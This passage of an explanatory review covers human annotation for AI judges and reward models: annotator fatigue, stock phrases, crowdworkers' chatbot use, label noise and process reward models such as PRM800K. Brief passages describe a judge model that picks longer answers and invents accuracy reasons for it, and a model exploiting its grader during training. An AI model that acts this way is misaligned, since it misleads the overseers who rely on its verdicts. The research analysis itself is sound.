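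*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) draws a related distinction between explanations in language datasets. Some hint at the mechanism behind a label, while others only point to evidence, such as supporting sentences, without showing how it leads to the label. The two kinds are easy to confuse because datasets call both "explanations".

A judge model may need only justifying reasons. Its purpose is to assess whether an answer is good, and the fact that respiration consumes oxygen helps with that whether or not the annotator had it in mind. Mathematicians similarly accept a proof even if its author guessed the result before writing it. Justifying reasons are also easier to check, because a second person can look up whether respiration consumes oxygen but not whether the first annotator was thinking about it.

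This weakens the fidelity premise, but fidelity still matters. Suppose annotators usually prefer longer answers but give accuracy as their reason. A model trained on their verdicts and reasons could learn to choose the longer answer and call it more accurate. Nothing would look wrong when the longer answer is also more accurate, but otherwise the model would have to invent a reason or contradict its own verdict. Fidelity also matters when the real reason is better than the stated one, as with the nurse who noticed a patient's grey skin but wrote down a slight temperature.

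Reasons that justify a verdict help a model only to the extent that wrong verdicts are harder than right ones to defend with true statements. This is probably true of arithmetic and factual claims, where a false defence is easy to expose. It is much less clear for questions of style, where almost any answer has something to praise.

### Getting closer to the real reason

The simplest remedy is to ask for reasons before the verdict. Wu recommends having annotators state their criteria before they commit to a verdict, but did not test such a procedure. According to Ericsson and Simon, putting thoughts into words changes how people think only when the instructions call for information they wouldn't otherwise attend to. Asking for reasons often does this, so it may also change the verdict. The change could be an improvement, since a decision that follows from stated criteria is easier to learn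 from. But it could also lead experts to favour whatever is easiest to put into words over accurate impressions they can't explain.

Annotators can also decide at a glance and then write their reasons before their verdict, so putting the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they came before the decision.

A more demanding method is a guided interview. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 30 students in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013). For some choices, the interviewer left the photograph face down and helped the student relive the decision, asking what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never asking why. The student turned over the photograph only after the interview. Students detected 80% of swaps after an interview and 33% without one.

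The improvement is large, but the interviewer knew which photographs were swapped, and anyone who spends half an hour recalling a face will find it easier to notice when another face replaces it. Better detection therefore doesn't prove that the students described their decisions accurately. The interviews also took 17 to 45 minutes each. At half an hour per interview, questioning three annotators about each of the 7,118 HelpSteer2 pairs would take more than 10,000 hours.

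Recording how annotators read is much cheaper. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text on screen so that 300 annotators had to move the mouse over it to read. In 54% of trials, annotators went back to a section they had already left, most often the answer they eventually chose. But the mouse record, like a click history, contains no reasons. One annotator lingered on an odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the answer that contained it. The record doesn't show whether the claim amused the annotator or nearly changed their mind.

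Developers could test causes more directly by editing the answers. In the oxygen task, they could correct the claim about respiration, leave the capital letters alone, and show the pair to new annotators. If the new group preferred the first list just as strongly, the error probably had little influence on the verdict, however often annotators mentioned it. Like the stockings experiment, this would show what influenced a group, but not what influenced any one person. But testing a sample of pairs would be enough to find out which kinds of stated reason tend to matter.

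## Shortcuts, fatigue and AI-written text in annotators' records

The quality premise requires annotators' reasoning to be careful and sound, however honestly they report it. Annotators often make hundreds of similar judgments for modest pay, so there is good reason to doubt that they all reason carefully or write all of the text themselves.

### What careless work leaves behind

Sometimes an annotator means to choose one answer and clicks the other. Satisficing, which is more deliberate, means doing just enough work to give an acceptable answer. Annotators may also drift, so that they judge the last pair of a session differently from the first. Each of these problems would show up differently in the records.

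| Problem | Likely mark in the verdicts | Likely mark in the written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | An isolated verdict that other annotators don't share | The reason argues for the rejected answer |
| Satisficing | Verdicts follow an easy cue, such as length | Short, vague remarks that would fit most answers |
| Drift | The annotator judges a repeated item differently later on | Reasons become thinner or use different criteria |
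| Stock phrases | Often none, since the verdict may be sound | The same wording appears under very different answers |
| Chatbot text | Verdicts match a model's unusually closely | Fluent text that resembles other annotators' text |

A second annotator will usually expose a random slip, but not a bias both annotators share, such as favouring longer answers. Written reasons make slips easier to find, because a reason that praises the rejected answer contradicts the verdict. They help less with satisficing, because "Clear and helpful" could be a lazy remark about either oxygen list or a brief one from somebody who read both carefully.

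### Whether annotators get worse with time

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), the largest study here, found little sign of fatigue in about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers described parts of photographs, wrote questions about them, or checked other people's questions and answers. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy in describing photographs fell from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end. Accuracy in checking rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. The busiest 1% of those describing photographs worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

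Hata and colleagues also tested directly whether workers satisfice, meaning they do only what they have to. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to stricter or more lenient standards for accepting work, and told some of them how they were doing. Workers kept to their usual quality whatever the standard, although satisficers should work less carefully under a lenient one. Weaker workers who faced a strict standard tended to leave.

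The workers' wording did become more repetitive. In the photograph descriptions, the share of two-word sequences that were unique fell from 82.4% to 78.4%. The change is small and hardly matters for a dataset of verdicts, but it matters more for a dataset of written reasons, because repeated wording gives a model less to learn from even if every statement is true.

These results may understate how much fatigue affects people who judge AI answers. Describing part of a photograph takes less concentration than finding an error in a long answer, and the workers could stop whenever they were tired. Hata and colleagues also measured time as a percentage of each person's total work, which would average out any decline at the end of each day.

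Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) found a large decline in agreement between annotators in a much smaller study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets collected as Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, adjusted for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels also grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students were working on autopilot.

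The runs of the same label are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem. About 43% of the tweets in the final dataset are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. A perfectly careful annotator who saw tweets in that mix in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 labels on average. A batch with more neutral tweets could produce longer runs even if the annotator were just as careful.

The fall in agreement is harder to dismiss, since neither the length of the tweets nor doubts about their language explained it. The best predictor was how far apart in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context, and that coursework and exams spread out the later batches. The software hid the students' labels from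 one another, but people who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together and talking, which would raise agreement without improving the labels. Three annotators are too few to show how common such a decline is.

Some annotators do get worse as they work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows real annotators through 200 images each. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, while another declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these people because they drifted, so the examples don't show how common drift is. They are compatible with the stable averages on Mechanical Turk, since a few people could easily stop paying attention without changing the average much.

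### Ratings with no preference behind them

An attentive annotator may still have no opinion to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings used to train AI systems do not reflect real preferences. In one dataset, the same person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to an identical exchange in which a user says "Hello" and a model offers to help. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as reflecting no preference and 14 as reflecting preferences made up on the spot.

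In one example from the second group, an annotator gave a score of 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator may have noticed a different quality each time. A written reason would show which one they had in mind. A reason for the "Hello" ratings would be misleading, because the annotator would have to invent a distinction to justify an arbitrary number. HelpSteer2's annotators could not declare a tie, which may have forced some of them to invent distinctions too.

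Ghafouri and colleagues also studied ratings of harmful requests. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version of the same request 0. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average.

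The choice of annotators can therefore change what a model learns about harm. But the remaining annotators didn't necessarily have better judgment, because somebody who rated every request 100 would be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody knows yet whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

### Models that learn the annotator

Researchers noticed the effect of annotators' habits well before AI judges were common. Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. Crowdworkers built the data by reading a first sentence and writing a second one for each of these three cases.

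Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair. Without the first, it should have done no better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time. It was right about 67% of the time on one large dataset and 53% on another. Workers asked to write a false sentence had often just added a word like "nobody", which gave away the label. Such accidental clues are called annotation artifacts.

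A year later, Geva, Goldberg and Berant asked in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) whether models also learn the habits of particular people. Models did better when the input identified who had written each example, and they often did worse on examples from people whose work was not in the training data. A few workers can easily produce most of a dataset. Hata and colleagues found that the busiest fifth of workers on Mechanical Turk did about 90% of the tasks.

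The same thing could happen to an oversight model. If one prolific annotator dislikes bullet points and calls every answer that uses them "hard to follow", a model may learn to say the same of clear answers that use bullet points. The model would score well on held-out pairs from that annotator, because the verdicts in those pairs would reflect the same dislike. Developers therefore need to test it on work by annotators whose records were not in its training data.

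### Annotators who use AI

A chatbot can now choose an annotator's verdict and write the reasons for it in seconds. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers for written answers, 44 had seen what they took to be AI-generated text. Nine respondents admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey itself.

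The 44% figure is a share of the researchers who responded, not of the text they collected. A researcher who spotted one suspicious answer among thousands counts the same as one who threw away half a dataset, and researchers who worry about chatbot-written text were probably more likely to respond. Velutharambath and colleagues cite more direct estimates from earlier studies. In one, 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. In another, 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

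Researchers mostly relied on style and unusually fast completion to spot AI use, although careful instructions can make a chatbot sound much more like a person. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-written answers, 25 removed them, but six left them in without special treatment.

Chatbot text may be correct, but a developer could have bought the same text directly from the chatbot for much less. A larger problem is that annotators who use the same chatbot will repeat its mistakes, and their agreement will then look like independent confirmation.

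Annotators can also lose this independence just by seeing AI suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and were free to reject them. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions, a majority applied 81–87%.

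The suggestions made annotators more confident but didn't save them time. They also made agreement look better, raising the share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators applied from 8% to as much as 38%. However, the annotators were now partly agreeing with GPT-4 instead of with one another. Making decisions based on data, one of the rarest themes in the vaccination conversations, went from 4 excerpts to 19.

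GPT-4's own score also rose, from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against the assisted labels. The model had not changed, so the increase came from the labels becoming more like its own. Some of its suggestions may have improved the labels, since the themes were subjective and there was no definitive answer key. But a developer who tests an AI judge against people who have seen its verdicts will overestimate how well it matches human judgment.

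*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for developers who have only verdicts, with no text to check for a chatbot's writing style and no correct answers. The developer has a language model label the tasks, then groups the tasks that received the same label. Within each group, the test measures how much more often a worker's answers match a colleague's on the same task than across different tasks.

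Suppose a model chose answer A in 100 pairs. Two careful annotators may both choose B in the same ten pairs because they noticed the same errors. Their choices then match more often on the same pair than on different pairs, so they get a positive score. An annotator who copied the model chose A every time. Those choices match a colleague's equally often on the same pair and on different pairs, so the score is zero.

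Zhang and colleagues tried the test on real preference data after replacing some workers with simulated cheats. It ranked a randomly chosen honest worker above a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for older methods. Checking a fifth to a half of the tasks was often enough.

The simulated cheats who used AI were in some ways easy to detect, because they copied it on every task. People who form their own view and then adjust it after asking a chatbot are much harder to detect. The test also works best when the developer uses the same model as the cheats, and it depends on people noticing things that the model misses. The experiments used GPT-4 and smaller models from the same period. Current models probably miss fewer of the things that careful people notice, which would make the test less effective.

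### How bad verdicts affect a reward model

Random slips do surprisingly little harm to the order in which a reward model ranks answers. Suppose that a share p of careful annotators prefer answer A, and that slips reverse a share q of all verdicts. The votes for A then consist of genuine votes that survived and votes for B that a slip turned around:

observed preference for A = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = q + (1 − 2q)p

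If 80% of people prefer A and slips reverse 20% of verdicts, A gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the votes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so it falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The reward model still scores A higher as long as slips reverse fewer than half of the verdicts, but the developer needs more data. For close calls, a 20% slip rate means the developer needs almost three times as many votes to establish which answer people prefer.

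Shortcuts that favour one kind of answer are more dangerous. Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer the shorter of two answers, but 20% of all verdicts come from annotators who always choose the longer one. The shorter answer then gets 48% of the votes (0.8 × 0.6) and loses. Collecting more verdicts from the same mix of annotators would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong preference.

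Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about stress. Annotators who work under the same distressing conditions may change their preferences in the same direction, and averaging across them would then not remove the change. This is plausible, but the paper contains only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no measurements.

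Wu, who also ran the experiments with swapped answers, tested the effect of random errors by reversing some verdicts in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the result, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 2 billion. Reversing about 16% of the verdicts halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for the smaller model, while the larger one required about 33%.

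Accuracy hardly changed when few verdicts were reversed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Reversing 50%, which leaves no information in the verdicts, lowered it by 17.4 points to the level of guessing. Wu concludes that the usual accuracy test can miss serious damage.

A reward model should become less sure as its data become noisier, so some narrowing of the gap is expected. In the example above, the formula predicts that the gap will halve when slips reverse about 22% of verdicts, which is between Wu's two figures. Changes in the model's choices are a better measure of the damage. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on unaltered data on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% reversed it disagreed on 20%. The small fall in accuracy understates this loss because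 some of the changed choices happened to agree with the test verdicts.

The smaller model also relied more on length as more verdicts were reversed. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no verdicts reversed to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half reversed, the scores were tiny, but longer answers still tended to score higher.

Errors on close calls did more damage than errors on obvious ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's choices changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the pairs with the largest gaps were reversed. This matters because annotators are most likely to be careless or undecided about close calls. But the experiment reversed every close call, which teaches the model the opposite preferences, while an annotator who guesses gets about half of them right and so only removes information.

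In a final test, each corrupted reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests. Models trained on more reversed verdicts picked worse answers, as graded by the original reward model, although the scores they gave their own picks rose with the number of candidates. The test therefore measures departure from the original model, which was itself trained on imperfect verdicts.

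### Why written reasons may behave differently

None of these results covers written reasons, because Wu's reward models learned only from verdicts. Careless reasons have no opposites to cancel them out, as verdicts do when a model learns a score, so a model trained to copy reasons also learns to produce careless ones.

Suppose that 30 of 100 reasons for similar answers are "This response is clear and informative", while the other 70, written by careful annotators, each describe a different, specific strength. The stock phrase has a probability of 0.3 and each careful reason only 0.01, so a model that always gave the most probable text would always give the stock phrase. A model that sampled its text would give it about 30% of the time. A minority of lazy annotators can therefore have a disproportionate effect on written reasons, whereas in choices between answers, random slips by a minority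 still leave the answer most annotators prefer ahead.

Written reasons may also make contamination easier to correct. Developers can find and remove repeated sentences while keeping the verdicts, and they can check factual claims. Whether the reasons help or hurt overall probably depends on whether developers do this before training on them.

### Which remedies work

Timing checks are easy to run, but the evidence for them is weak. The Setswana students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but most of the speedup came while their agreement was still high, and agreement on individual tweets was unrelated to speed. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labelling, found that the time workers took had a correlation of only 0.227 with the share of correct labels they found, and 0.036 with the share of their own labels that were correct. A timing check can catch someone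 who claims to have compared two long essays in four seconds, but it would have missed the people who followed GPT-4's suggestions, because they took longer than the people who had none.

A limit on session length would have helped with the annotator whose work deteriorated badly after 120 images, but it might do little for most people, judging by the stable accuracy on Mechanical Turk. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having everyone label the same batch within a set period and watching for long runs of one label, but they haven't tested either measure.

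Some drift happens between sessions, and developers can look for it by secretly repeating items. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two annotators who judged whether certain rhetorical contrasts in research papers were annoying. One gave the same label again on 61 of 80 repeats, and the other on 67. For one set of papers, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days but stayed flat within each batch, so shorter sessions would not have prevented the rise. Hidden repeats can't reveal an annotator who makes the same mistake every time.

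Hiring several annotators per item works well against independent slips. In the earlier example, where 68% of verdicts favour A after slips, a majority of three annotators chooses A about 76% of the time and a majority of five about 81%. Adding annotators doesn't help when they share a shortcut or use the same chatbot. It is also unclear how to combine several written reasons, since they can't be averaged. Developers could give more weight to a fault that several people named, provided they named it independently.

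Another option is to screen workers early. Hata and colleagues used workers' first five tasks to predict their accuracy over the last tenth of their tasks, with an average error of 3.4%. Screening this way would remove consistently poor workers after only a few tasks, but it would miss anyone who starts well and later turns to a chatbot.

The best direct evidence that cleaning data improves a reward model comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million pairs of answers from public sources. To correct the verdicts, people carefully checked a small set, and language models then judged many more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting reward model, while adding checked pairs steadily did. Reversing the verdicts on some of the rejected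 pairs and returning them to the training data also helped, which suggests that many of those verdicts had been wrong.

Human filtering raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. A second experiment started from a reward model that scored 71.0 and varied how the people worked.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
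| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and rules for using them | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first gain may be noise, because the three sets of pairs in this experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them. The last gain is large enough to take seriously. The full rules required annotators to look up factual claims and have a language model run any code, but the annotators remained responsible for the verdict. So ordinary human attention added little, and most of the gain came from better information and actual checks.

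This seems to conflict with the finding that AI suggestions make annotators more likely to agree with the AI. The difference may be that a search result or a failed program gives an annotator a reason to disagree with the AI, which a suggested label does not. But Liu and colleagues did not test which tools were responsible for the improvement. Language models also wrote the first drafts of the task descriptions, so some of the improvement could come from annotators moving closer to those models' views, if the benchmark answers reflect the same views.

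Liu and colleagues also trained their reward models only on verdicts, so the gains don't show how the same checks would affect written reasons. An annotator who looks up a fact could correct a false reason as well as a wrong verdict, but the new reason wouldn't show how the first annotator decided.

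## Training on people's marks for single reasoning steps

People who mark the steps of a solution as right or wrong don't have to explain their judgments, so their marks contain no invented reasons or stock phrases. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known collection of such marks, OpenAI's PRM800K, and the process reward model trained on it.

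### How people labelled PRM800K

OpenAI collected the labels with the data company Scale. Labellers read solutions by a version of GPT-4 to problems from MATH, a public set of competition problems, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative.

The goal of one solution is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The first two steps restate the goal and propose factoring both numbers into primes, and the labeller marked both neutral. The next step wrongly factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller marked it negative and stopped, so the other 13 steps have no marks. Labelling took a little over four and a half minutes. At that rate, the roughly 75,000 solutions in the final dataset would take nearly 6,000 hours.

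The labelling instructions defined a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, and all other steps were negative. The paper's main text instead describes neutral as a mark for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. The example fits the instructions better, because a proposal to factor two numbers is not ambiguous.

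Labellers stopped at the first error mainly to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both types of label give the same information about a correct solution, and both show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but only step labels show where it is. Stopping early also saves work and avoids having to decide whether a valid step from a wrong value counts as correct, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *ProcessBench* is debatable. For example, a solution might find that x is 2 when it should be 3, then correctly double it to get 4.

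To qualify, labellers had to agree with Lightman and colleagues' own marks at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more problems with known marks into each round of work and removed labellers whose quality fell too far, which would also catch some who had tired. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method.

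The researchers chose mostly solutions that were hard to judge. In each of ten rounds, they generated many solutions per problem, scored them with their current best process reward model, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that had wrong final answers. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve the model. As a result, about 14% of the labelled solutions end in a correct answer, although about 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

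### From marks to a score

To train the reward model, Lightman and colleagues showed it a problem and a solution up to the end of some step, and trained it to predict the person's mark for that step. The trained model gives each step a probability of being correct, with neutral counted as correct. The score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities. For a solution with four steps, this might be

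0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.99 ≈ 0.55

The model is therefore about 55% confident that the solution contains no mistakes, and most of its doubt comes from the third step.

Labellers stopped at the first error, so they only marked a step if they had accepted every step before it. The model therefore learns how likely a step is to be correct given that the earlier ones are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all the steps are correct, even if the steps are not independent.

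The product also creates a bias against long solutions. If the model gives each step of a 30-step solution 0.98, the score is again about 0.55. The long solution has no suspicious step, yet it scores no better than the short one with a step at 0.60. This is fair if each step really has a 2% chance of being wrong, but not if the model gives 0.98 to steps that are almost certainly right, such as a restatement of the question.

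Scoring each solution by its lowest step probability would avoid the problem, giving 0.98 for the long solution and 0.60 for the short one. In practice, the choice made little difference. Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps as correct or as wrong for each, and the four versions solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of test problems. The product with neutral steps counted as correct did best.

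### Results on competition problems and newer exams

The main test used 500 MATH problems that were not in the training data. GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each, a reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a program checked the final answer. The researchers compared the process reward model with an outcome reward model and with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. They repeated the comparison, with 100 solutions per question, on American exams published after GPT-4's training text had been collected.

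| Test | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12, maths competitions (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All newer exams (234) | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The exam results are some evidence for the reach premise, because the labels covered only mathematics and the reward model also did well in chemistry and physics. But the tests are small, and the work they cover is fairly similar to the labelled mathematics. On the AMC questions, the reward model's lead over the outcome reward model is three or four questions.

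The MATH comparison isn't quite fair, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The outcome reward model learned from more than ten times as many solutions, but these were ordinary solutions rather than ones chosen to fool a reward model. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used labels from the large process reward model. The models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. Outcome labels also worked better when they came from the large model than when a program checked the final answer, because the large model could reject right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Part of the advantage of step labels therefore comes from not approving such solutions, and the rest from showing where the mistake is.

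The researchers used the same arrangement to measure the benefit of choosing convincing wrong solutions for labeling. They estimated that choosing solutions at random would require about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same performance. The model trained on the largest chosen set performed slightly worse than the trend predicted. Retraining the model that chose the solutions, as the PRM800K project itself had done, brought no further gain in these experiments and made training unstable.

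Lightman and colleagues also argue that step labels are safer, because they reward a model for reasoning that people endorse. Their experiments don't test this. They used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them, and it is during such training that a model might learn to exploit its grader.

### Why an earlier study found less difference

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had found much smaller gains at DeepMind on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. A model that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, compared with 22.3% for a model that learned to copy people's written solutions.

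The larger difference was in the reasoning behind right answers. Of the solutions that reached the right answer, 19.8% of the verdict-only model's contained a mistaken step, compared with 11.4% for the model that copied people. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The verdict-only model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and got the right answer, 12. The error rates are uncertain because the two people who checked each solution often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both people noticed would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting every mistake that either noticed would raise it to 31.7%.

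Uesato and colleagues tested learning from step labels separately from copying written solutions. They collected 9,856 step labels and used them to train a reward model, which chose among solutions from a model trained to copy people's solutions. Its choices had wrong answers 14.1% of the time, compared with 14.8% for a reward model trained on final answers alone. Mistaken steps behind right answers were also about equally rare, at 3.5% and 4.4% respectively.

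One explanation is that the outcome reward model had learned to check steps anyway. Its predictions for single steps agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Recognising a bad step may be easier than working out the final answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that outcome labels may not teach a model to check steps in other domains, where bad reasoning is more likely to produce an outcome that people approve of.

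Lightman and colleagues attribute the different results to scale, since they had about 80 times as many step labels. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions with correct final answers. The experts found a mistaken step in 3.5% of solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Step labels add little when right answers almost always come from right reasoning, as on GSM8K. The solutions came from twelve open models available in 2024, so newer models may make fewer such mistakes on the same problems.

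### Labels from repeated completions

Harder problems are also more expensive for people to label. For ProcessBench, a test of whether models can find the first error in a solution, Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics. These experts hesitated so much that the team gave them worked solutions for comparison. Up to five experts marked each solution until three agreed, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts agreed on the location of the error less than half the time.

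*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a second model, called a completer. The completer takes a problem with a known answer and a solution up to some step, and finishes the solution several times. The step's soft label is the fraction of attempts that reach the known answer, so three successes in eight give 0.375. Its hard label is 1 if any attempt reaches the answer and 0 otherwise.

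This changes what the label means. A person marks whether a step is correct, whereas the completer estimates whether a solution containing that step can still succeed. A completer can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, or fail after a correct one because the rest of the problem is too hard. More attempts can make hard labels worse. If the completer has a 5% chance of getting from a wrong step to the right answer, that step will be labeled correct about 19% of the time with four attempts and about 34% of the time with eight.

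Hard labels based on four attempts per step matched people's marks on 86% of 160 steps from grade-school problems, and accuracy fell with more attempts. That check used a 70-billion-parameter model as the completer, but the labels in the training data came from a much smaller completer with eight attempts, so their accuracy may be below 86%.

The money goes to computing instead of labour. The dataset contains about 440,000 solutions, so if each has six steps, eight attempts per step require roughly 21 million completions. Wang, Li and colleagues say this is still far cheaper than paying people.

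A reward model trained on automatic step labels chose among 256 solutions by a Llama 2 model to each of 500 MATH problems, and its choice was correct for 44.5% of them. An outcome reward model chose correctly for 40.4%, and majority voting for 39.4%. Training on the automatic labels also gave better results than training on PRM800K in this setting, but PRM800K is about a quarter the size of the automatically labeled dataset and contains only GPT-4's solutions, which differ from Llama's.

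Wang, Li and colleagues also used the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which raised another model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. Using outcome scores instead raised it to 31.3%. When a reward model of the same size then chose among the improved model's solutions, it did slightly worse than majority voting. The researchers suspect that the reward model was no longer strong enough to supervise the model it had helped to train.

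### Human, automatic and AI-judge labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared three sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on PRM800K, on labels from completions, and on labels from a larger language model asked to check each step. They tested how often each reward model picked a correct answer from eight solutions, and how well it found errors in ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the model must identify the first wrong step, with accuracy on flawless ones, and a model that approves everything scores zero.

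| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers picked | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The model trained on people's labels was the best at finding errors, though it had the fewest training examples. Its lead was wide on olympiad-level problems, even though its training set, PRM800K, contains only MATH problems. But people's labels didn't help the reward model pick answers, and none of the four models did better than majority voting, which got 66.2%.

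Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A reward model that detects the flaw may reject such a solution and lose a point, while one that misses the flaw accepts the solution and gains a point. Picking answers is therefore a poor test of whether a model can identify sound reasoning, and the main results for PRM800K rely on this test.

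They also found that labels from completions need a different scoring rule. Suppose the completer's chances of success after each of four correct steps are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, rising because less work remains. The product is only 0.24, although the solution is right. Each number already includes the difficulty of the remaining steps, so multiplying them counts the same difficulty several times. Using only the last number worked better for these labels, while the product or the minimum worked better for labels from people and AI judges.

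Automatic labels soon did better than people's. Zhang and colleagues combined the automatic methods, keeping only solutions where the completions and the AI judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the total in a first experiment. Reward models trained on this filtered data scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, well above the 56.5 from PRM800K. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 87.9 when given only instructions to find the first error.

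This result shows that a developer can train a better error finder without buying human step labels, provided the problems have known answers to check the completions against. It doesn't show that automatic labels are more accurate than people's, because the filtered dataset was much larger and its solutions came from the Qwen team's own models instead of GPT-4.

### Process reward models in 2026

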